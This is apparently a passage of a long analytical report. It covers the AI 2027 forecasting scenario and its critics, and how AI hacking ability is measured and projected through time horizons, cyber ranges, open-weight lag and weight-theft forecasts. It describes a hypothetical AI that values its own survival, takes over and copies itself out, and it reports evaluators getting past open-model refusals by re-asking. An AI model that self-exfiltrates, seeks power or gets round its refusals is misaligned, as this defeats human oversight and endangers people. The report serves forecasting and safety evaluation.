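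Alongside the story, the team published research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. According to Lifland, some supplements influenced the story more than others. The team forecast computing power early and copied the numbers into the story. For AI goals, it listed several hypotheses and chose the one it considered most likely, in which AI comes to value things like resources and survival for their own sake because they are useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalled giving this hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or halving the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped to space out the milestones, but otherwise these two supplements mainly explained the team's reasoning.

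The story is set in 2027 because of Kokotajlo's judgement at the start of the project, not because of the timelines model. The errors that titotal later found in the model therefore undermine the date less than they might seem to, but the model also gave the date less independent support than readers were likely to assume.

The largest round of comments came on a draft from December 2024, and the team spent the next few months revising it. AI Futures Project's *About Us* thanks dozens of reviewers by name, but this doesn't mean they agreed with the result. One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had read "a little piece of it in draft" and later called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging.

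The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show how things could also go well. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in *Footnotes* that this was harder because they had to find a path to a good outcome "starting from a rather difficult situation". They were no longer just asking what would happen next. Lifland said they tried for a while to write an ending in which success did not depend on solving alignment during a pause of two or three months, but they could not make the necessary international politics seem realistic. That failure may be more informative than the ending they published, in which humanity is lucky several times.

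### Prediction, argument or recommendation?

*AI 2027* grew out of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He began the post at a workshop where participants had a few hours to write stories about the future. Many wrote a day in the life of a fictional character, while Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year timeline. He then worked on it about half-time for two months. Both works were attempts to guess what would happen. He considers this the main difference from most fiction, where writers choose events to entertain or to prove a point.

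*Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, also makes predictions but is mainly an argument. It extrapolates effective compute to conclude that AGI by 2027 is plausible, then argues that American AI companies must protect their secrets from China and that the US government will end up running an AGI project. Readers can accept the extrapolation and still reject what Aschenbrenner wants governments to do.

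The AI Futures Project published its next large scenario in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this story, called *Plan A*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. They do so, in Rodriguez and Cox's summary, through a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions and leaves a decade for work on alignment. Companies in several countries continue to develop AI, slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that these companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

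One reason to write a recommendation as a story is to test it. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals prove flawed when someone tries to write a plausible future in which they help. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander similarly suggests asking politicians who propose measures such as a ban on data centres whether they have a vision of where it all ends.

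These purposes call for different kinds of criticism:

| Work | Main purpose | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) | Prediction | Events that differ from the story |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Argument | A false premise, or a conclusion that doesn't follow |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Prediction | Events that differ from the story |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | Recommendation | Evidence that the plan would fail or do harm if governments tried it |

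In practice the categories overlap. *AI 2027* aimed to help people steer toward a better future, and the computer scientist Ben Recht has objected that people always frame scenarios to advance their own goals. *Plan A* also includes an ordinary prediction, that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if governments did nothing. That prediction will have been wrong if governments do nothing and 2030 passes without superintelligence, whatever the merits of the plan.

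### The conjunction problem

The more a story specifies, the less likely it is to come true in full. For example, ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all happening. Marcus does the same calculation with much lower probabilities. He supposes that eight developments must all occur for the race ending to come true, gives each a 5% chance (which he calls generous), and assumes for simplicity that they are independent. The result is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

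Independence is doing most of the work here. The probability of a whole series of steps is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × …

where each term is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. An AI that has automated coding is much more likely than today's AI to automate the rest of AI research, and a government that has seen both happen is more likely to intervene. If Marcus's eight developments always came together or not at all, the probability of all eight would be 5%, more than a billion times his figure.

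The steps in a scenario are presumably partly correlated. For example, suppose AI progress is equally likely to be generally fast or generally slow, and each of ten steps has a 98% chance of happening if progress is fast and 62% if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all ten is ½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰, or about 41%, compared with 11% if the steps were independent. Early steps also provide evidence about later ones. If the first three happen, the chance of the other seven rises to 70%, whereas with independent steps it would stay at 21%.

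Some steps in a scenario could also happen in other ways. In *AI 2027*, one advance comes from letting AI reason in a dense internal code instead of words. Marcus dismisses this as science fiction, but any advance of that size would be enough for the plot. If three independent techniques each had a 40% chance of providing it, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

Marcus has a better argument about timing, which is that one late step in a chain of events delays everything after it. The effect appears even in Lifland's own forecasts. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his median dates for an automated coder and for AGI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. The figures differ because both stages could take far longer than their medians. A story that gives every stage its median length would therefore reach AGI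 nearly two years before Lifland's median date, even if every stage seemed reasonable.

Kokotajlo has another answer to the conjunction problem. He agrees that the probability of "literally this scenario" is extremely small, but expects broad similarities between the story and what happens. The authors tried to choose the most likely option on the main points, including timing, misalignment and government involvement. The story's best-known detail, that the AI kills everyone, was not one of those points. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources, though many of his co-authors put the probability close to 50% when they wrote the story.

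This defence is fair as long as the forecasters choose their main points in advance. To their credit, they included many numbers that others can grade, and they indicated where their confidence drops. AI Futures Project describes April 2027, when the fictional company has just built a superhuman coder, as the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The development of superintelligence and both endings come after that.

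### The dispute over the title

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing. By publication, 2027 was only his most likely year, and the authors' medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, as Kokotajlo and Lifland later specified. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly, Alexander wrote at the launch, "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about an 80% chance that things would go more slowly. In the foreword, the authors called the scenario "our best guess" and mentioned their later medians only in a footnote.

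In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that his estimate for AGI was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, treated this as a retraction. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus also said Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade, which was barely true, since a median around 2030 makes arrival this decade nearly as likely as not. Marcus said AGI would not arrive during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, but Kokotajlo still gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

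The authors responded on 22 November by adding a paragraph to the foreword about the difference between their most likely year and their medians. In January, AI Futures Project wrote that it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. The record supports this, but few readers study footnotes, and putting a single year in the title made the misunderstanding likely. Lifland acknowledged to AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team expected. One of Kokotajlo's medians did later fall in 2027. It was his August 2026 forecast for the automated coder, an earlier milestone than AGI.

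### Do vivid stories make readers overconfident?

Marcus compares *AI 2027* to the "Linda problem", an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, most people judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Another experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper is closer to AI forecasting. In 1982, they asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The average answers were 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Adding a plausible cause made the break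 seem more than three times as likely, even though a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason.

Writing several scenarios doesn't reliably keep forecasters from overestimating how likely each one is. Philip Tetlock found that when experts worked through detailed stories about a country's possible futures, they raised their estimates of how likely many of those futures were, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%.

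Neither experiment tested readers of a long scenario with footnotes and charts, who might be more careful or might be more impressed. *AI 2027* was meant to have an emotional effect. Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Marcus objects that the narrative sometimes replaces explanation, as when readers learn of a powerful new AI from a briefing to the president but never find out how it works. Kokotajlo says that some people think he and his co-authors are more certain than they are, but that most do not.

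He hoped that rival scenarios would correct any false certainty by showing readers a branching set of possible futures. The group offered $2,500 for good ones and received about 15 entries, most of them very poor in Kokotajlo's view. As a result, most readers have seen only one detailed scenario.

### Can a forecast change what it predicts?

A forecast with millions of readers could affect events. Marcus argues that *AI 2027* speeds up the race it warns about, because it helps AI companies raise money and encourages hawks in Washington and Beijing. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this concern worries him a bit. But he replies that companies would find other excuses for what they already want to do, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading.

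The best-documented reader is Vance, who appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Asked about a pause in AI development, Vance said he did not know and worried that China would not pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that the story completely failed to persuade him. That may be right, but his answer is also poor evidence for Marcus's view, because American politicians were worried about losing to China long before *AI 2027*. Krishnan's anger suggests that at least one other official had taken the forecast seriously. Marcus doesn't identify a policy or an investment that would have been different without the forecast.

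Another possible route is through training data, because a model that learns from stories about AI takeovers might imitate them. Kokotajlo agrees that developers should remove *AI 2027* from their training data, but he compares this to removing raccoons from a rocket's machinery, since people still shouldn't board the rocket afterwards. This is a good reason to distrust an AI that would imitate such stories, but it doesn't show that the stories are harmless.

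The authors would prefer the story to have the opposite effect, and write that they hope the events they depict do "not come to pass". If it persuaded governments to slow AI down, its later dates would be wrong, and a reader comparing the story with events could easily mistake the warning's success for a forecasting error.

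## How is the growth of automated hacking ability measured and projected?

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* assume that AI will become very good at breaking into computer systems. Researchers can already test this assumption, unlike most others in those scenarios. Since 2025, several groups have measured how fast AI hacking is improving. Most have adapted METR's time horizon to security tasks, and some have also had models attack a simulated company network.

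### Timing hackers

METR's method requires tasks of many lengths, an automatic check for success, and human completion times for comparison. Capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions provide all three. Contestants attack deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A program can check the flag, and the competition's records show when each team found it.

Contestants differ enormously in speed, so a time horizon depends on whose times are used. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes an AI track at a March 2025 competition for which 8,129 human teams registered. The best AI agent finished in the top 10% of all teams, and in the top 21% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one challenge. The track's organisers calculated a time horizon from the times of the top 1% of human teams. Using such fast teams makes the horizon shorter,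 as using experienced insiders did in METR's tests.

In mid-2025, the software engineer Sean Peters ran a broader pilot study. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) pooled 552 tasks from five collections. The shortest were terminal commands that take an expert about a second, and the longest was a competition problem that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019, reaching six minutes.

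Peters called this a rough research note. Only 40 of the tasks had times from real competitions. Peters estimated the rest, mostly with help from an AI model, and gave each tested model a single attempt at each task. The trend line was based on seven models, none released between March 2022 and June 2024. OpenAI's small o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3, which Peters attributed to noise. Peters projected that the horizon would reach a full week in a little over five years, but the stated doubling time implies about three and a half years for a 40-hour week and four and a half for 168 hours.

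### Lyptus Research

Peters and a collaborator, Jack Payne, set out to fix the pilot's weaknesses. Peters planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and to run each model three to five times per task. Peters also planned to add flaws from real software, because every long task in the pilot had come from a competition. In *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters writes that the project grew into Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit.

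Lyptus's 2026 study used 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours when limited to processing two million tokens of text per attempt.

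The pilot's doubling time of five months and the new study's 5.7 months cover different periods, so their similarity does not confirm the pilot's result. Over the pilot's period, from 2019 onwards, Lyptus found a doubling time almost twice as long. Much of the difference comes from the oldest models. Extending the pilot's trend backwards from six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a tenth of a second, whereas Lyptus put it at 30 seconds.

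The studies also give different horizon lengths. At the pilot's growth rate, a six-minute horizon in the spring of 2025 would have reached 24 minutes ten months later, in February 2026. Lyptus measured a horizon eight times as long. Progress may have sped up, but Lyptus also used different tasks, human times and budgets, and the headline figures aren't enough to separate these effects. Forecasters can compare horizons within either study but shouldn't fit a trend across the two.

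### The AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on its own private hacking tasks. Models are less likely to have seen the answers to these in training, as Peters thought they almost certainly had for many of the pilot's public tasks. AISI also uses a stricter threshold of 80% reliability, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

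AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the doubling time. In November 2025, the institute estimated eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends.

The choice of doubling time soon matters a great deal. The table applies the AISI and Lyptus estimates to the same starting horizon of three hours:

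| Doubling time | Basis | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | Lyptus, models since 2019 | 7.0 hours | 16 hours |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 8.5 hours | 24 hours |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, models since 2024 | 12.9 hours | 56 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 17.6 hours | 103 hours |

AISI warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The caution is warranted, because the estimated doubling time fell by about 40% in three months and two new models then beat the revised trend. AISI found that leaving out any single model changed the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore doesn't depend heavily on any one model, but this check doesn't test the decision to start the trend in late 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results over the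 same period. The two figures support each other to some extent, although they cover models from many of the same companies.

Nobody can tell from these tasks how far above the trend the April models were. The longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI left open whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

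The human times are another weak point. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. The same percentage error on every task would not affect the doubling time. But if the estimates are right for short tasks and double the true times for the tasks that determine the newest models' horizons, there were 2.2 doublings instead of 3.2 over the roughly 15 months to February 2026, and the true doubling time would be nearly seven months.

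A task's length is also an imperfect guide to its difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. Yet both models had solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the time-horizon tests.

### How much is the AI allowed to spend?

When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At 5.7 months per doubling, that 3.4-fold increase (1.76 doublings) would take ten months. A forecaster who relied on the smaller budget could therefore be ten months late in predicting what the model can do for someone who pays for five times as many tokens.

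Part of this gain may come from the second attempt itself, because Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study. If failures were purely random, a second attempt would raise a 50% success rate to 75% even with no extra budget. With a success curve as shallow as the one in METR's 2025 data, that alone would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 2.8. Models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so the real effect is probably much smaller, but ten months is better treated as an upper estimate.

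AISI and the security firm Irregular found separate evidence that token budgets matter when they gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow, up to 50 million in AISI's case. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the agency's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

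Older models gained less from the extra tokens because they tended to get stuck. A fixed limit therefore holds back the newest models most, which makes the measured doubling time too long. But if evaluators raised the limit with every generation, the trend would reflect both better models and more tokens, and a forecaster would have to project both. AISI keeps its limit at 2.5 million tokens because without one, recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon.

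Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. If a $50 attempt works one time in ten, each success costs $500. If doubling the budget to $100 makes it work four times in ten, each success costs $250. Beyond some point, the cost per success rises again because the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The sums are small in any case, with AISI's attempts at 50 million tokens costing about $10 on average and never more than $60.

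### From single tasks to whole networks

A real intrusion involves many tasks in sequence, and an AI that is good at each of them may still fail to combine them. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex did well on individual skills but completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. AISI tests whether AIs can combine tasks by using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system.

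*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Because the later steps take longer, AISI estimated that those 22 would take an expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

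Extending those averages in a straight line would have put a typical complete run about four years away. But in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, as Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported. This comparison somewhat overstates the forecast's error, because AISI now allowed up to 100 million tokens and most of the model's runs still fell short. Even so, the average number of steps had given little indication that any model would finish so soon.

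| Model | Range | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in the first report) |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

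*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts. The later version succeeded in six of ten, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. If the nine successes had been distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the later version would have had six or more of them almost a fifth of the time. Its results on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, are better evidence that it had improved.

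AISI has also raised its estimate of how long a human would take to complete The Last Ones, from 14 hours to about 20. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a revision of that size moves a forecast by less than two and a half months. It would matter more to a forecast based on The Last Ones alone.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents a company that does sensitive research, and its defences follow many recommended practices. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, even though it had the best results on The Last Ones in the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match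 frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Henry de Zoete, chief executive of AISI, which built the range, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate probably above 78%.

Once a model always succeeds, only time and cost can show further progress. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429, so both figures fell by about 60%. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

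Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended, however. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The results therefore don't show that either model could have got in from outside. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. Still, once inside, both models found a route that nobody had planted, which no model had needed to do on AISI's earlier ranges.

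Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by contrast, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened", and the setup error may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" hacking risk also depends on the word. A model meets it if it can either devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems. AISI considers its results to support that rating for both models, though the case would be stronger if the models had started where AISI intended.

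### Defenders and safeguards

None of these ranges had human defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that when Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones, AISI acknowledged that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The tests also did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy added automated protection on each machine, but had no security staff or AI to respond to an intrusion.

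Detection could change the results a great deal. Suppose a break-in takes 30 actions, each with a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. An AI that always succeeds on an unguarded network would succeed only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). At $168 per attempt, an attacker with plenty of similar targets would still pay only about $800 per success, although a failed attempt also warns the defenders.

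Evading detection, the skill that matters most against a defended network, seems to be improving slowly. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scores rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but forecasts based on undefended targets may be projecting the abilities that are growing fastest. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that competition tasks may be close to saturation and recommends tests with active defenders. Evaluators would need to run such tests on several generations of models to measure how fast AI is improving against defended networks.

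Real networks are easier to attack than Zero Energy in some ways. It was small and tidy, with no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, and most companies are less careful than its designers were. AISI also notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, because it was measuring what the models can do. The results therefore do not describe what an ordinary customer would get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 15-hour attack requires the model to cooperate repeatedly, so occasionally tricking it may not be enough. Ability without safeguards is still more useful for forecasting, because safeguards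 may not stay in place when a comparable model becomes free to download.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor its users or withdraw it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore an estimate of how long defenders have before a new ability becomes widely available.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on 70 narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on cyber ranges. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months. This happens to equal its recent doubling time for the length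 of tasks models can complete, so the open models it tested could handle tasks about half as long as frontier models could.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, AISI's lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The 2025 lag would correspond to a factor of 2.4 to 4.4.

Open models were also cheaper. A 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on the ranges, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Its safeguards did little to hinder AISI, which got past occasional refusals by asking again.

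GPT-6.2 Astra launched in mid-November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put the release of an open model of similar ability between March and June 2027. This assumes that open models keep pace with the frontier, which has sped up since AISI measured the lag. AISI compared open models with closed models released by February 2026, before the jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and said its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

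## How do forecasters get from hacking ability to real-world damage?

An AI that can break into a simulated company causes no damage until someone with access to it attacks a real organisation, gets past the defences and does something costly there. A forecast of damage has to estimate every one of these steps:

annual damage = attackers with a capable AI × share willing to use it × attempts per attacker × chance of success × average loss per success

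Tests of hacking ability bear directly on only one of these terms, the chance of success, and even for that term they mostly leave out the defenders.

Suppose 100 criminal groups have the same AI hacking tool, 40% of them are willing to use it on companies, and each of those makes 25 attempts a year. If 5% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, at an average cost to the victim of £200,000, annual damage is £10 million. Now suppose the tool's time horizon doubles. The table shows four possible outcomes. All numbers in this example and the table are invented.

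| What happens when ability doubles | Attempts | Success rate | Average loss | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1,000 | 6% | £200,000 | £12 million |
| Defenders use the same AI to fix their own flaws | 1,000 | 4% | £200,000 | £8 million |
| Attacks get cheaper, so groups make three times as many, on smaller victims | 3,000 | 6% | £100,000 | £18 million |
| A free version raises the number of groups with access to 400 | 4,000 | 6% | £200,000 | £48 million |

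The success rate does not necessarily double when the time horizon doubles, because much ordinary hacking was never limited by the length of the task. On the success curve from METR's 2025 software data, doubling the horizon raises the chance of success from 50% to 64% for a task as long as the old horizon, but only from 88% to 93% for a task a tenth as long.

The average loss is hard to estimate because a single attack can cost an enormous amount. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) cites UK government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year. Jaguar Land Rover alone reported about £196 million in direct costs from one attack in 2025. Suppose that in the invented example, one in every 1,000 successful attacks costs £1 billion. The average loss then rises sixfold to £1.2 million, but with 50 successes a year, 95% of years have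 no £1 billion attack. A forecaster who estimated the average from a few of those years would miss five sixths of the expected damage.

### What AI adds to an unskilled attacker

The number of capable attackers depends on how much skill a person needs to use the AI. In 2025, RAND gave hacking challenges to novices and to more technical people, some with a background in security. Participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots available that August. Using AI produced no statistically significant improvement in their results, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

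RAND's researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target. If real systems work the same way, a company that doesn't fully clean up after a break-in may be cheaper to attack again.

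A forecast based on the 2025 result, that AI would do little for novices, would have been wrong within eight months. But RAND's later study used newer models and had them act on their own instead of advising a person. Claude Code was already on sale in August 2025, so novices using it then might have done better than the chatbot study implied, and some of the apparent jump may come from the choice of product. The later study also included no novices, so RAND's conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one given how little the researchers contributed.

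Even if it is right, it says nothing about how many of those people want to attack anyone.

### Stolen models and the *AI 2027* security forecast

A company can deny hackers access to its best model only while no one else has a copy. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the security supplement to *AI 2027*, projects when someone will steal the weights (trained parameters) of the leading American model.

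The forecast uses five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined for RAND in 2024, each corresponding to a kind of attacker. Level 1 is a hobbyist with $1,000, level 3 a criminal syndicate or a malicious insider with up to $1 million, and level 4 an ordinary operation by a state's hackers with up to $10 million. Level 5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 people and $1 billion. In Dean's version, a company has reached a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's attacker from stealing its model weights within two months.

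| Dean's forecast for the leading US company | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Security level for research secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hacking horizon of its best AI | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chance that the AI could copy itself out | <1% | <1% | <1% | 4% | 30% |

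(The hacking horizon here is the length of task, for a team of five top professionals, at which the AI succeeds half the time without costing more than they would. It is not comparable with the horizons that AISI or Lyptus measured.)

In the story, China steals the weights in early 2027, when the company can stop a criminal gang but not a state. Secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are much smaller. An employee can memorise a useful idea, but weights run to terabytes, so a company can try to keep them in by restricting the fast connections out of its data centres. Dean says that stealing weights takes about a million times as much bandwidth as stealing secrets, though the figures given, a kilobyte against two terabytes a month, make it two billion times.

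Much of this rests on polls at two workshops. At one in November 2024, 21 of the 27 people who answered agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model before 2030. However, they had chosen to attend an AI security workshop, and the question allowed three years more than the story does. At the second, ten people gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn of a 2027 theft within a month, and a 33% chance that, once it knew, it would urgently raise security to level 5 within six months. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance of both. Dean raised the estimate for early detection, because the government in the story is already watching closely, and allowed about a year for reaching level 5.

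The hacking horizons for 2027 rely even less on hacking data. They grow from 5 hours to 200,000 hours in one year, which takes 15 doublings, or one every 24 days. Dean gets this rate by tying hacking ability to how much AI speeds up AI research, which the scenario has rising from 2 times to 1,000 times over the same year. If takeoff is slower, these figures will be too high.

Dean puts a number on damage, which few forecasters do. The ten participants thought that one country's AI would need a hacking horizon about 23 times as long as its rival's to gain an extra month's lead through three months of sabotage. In the scenario, the American AI's horizon reaches 50 times the Chinese AI's by December 2027, and Dean puts the slowdown in Chinese AI research from sabotage at 40%.

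Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. That resembles Dean's forecast for 2026, though it is only one person's guess.

### Official projections

Government agencies have intelligence about who wants to attack whom, which outside forecasters lack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, also uses probability terms with fixed meanings, so its judgements can be scored as forecasts. On the government's standard scale, "unlikely" means 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

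NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the agency's first assessment of the subject, looked two years ahead from January 2024. Its May 2025 successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. It expected the most important change to be in finding and exploiting software flaws. It also judged it highly likely that criminals would try to get around the safeguards of commercial models and sell the result as a service. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would still be needed. The assessment also warned that "technical surprise is likely", a sensible warning but one that is somewhat hard to prove wrong.

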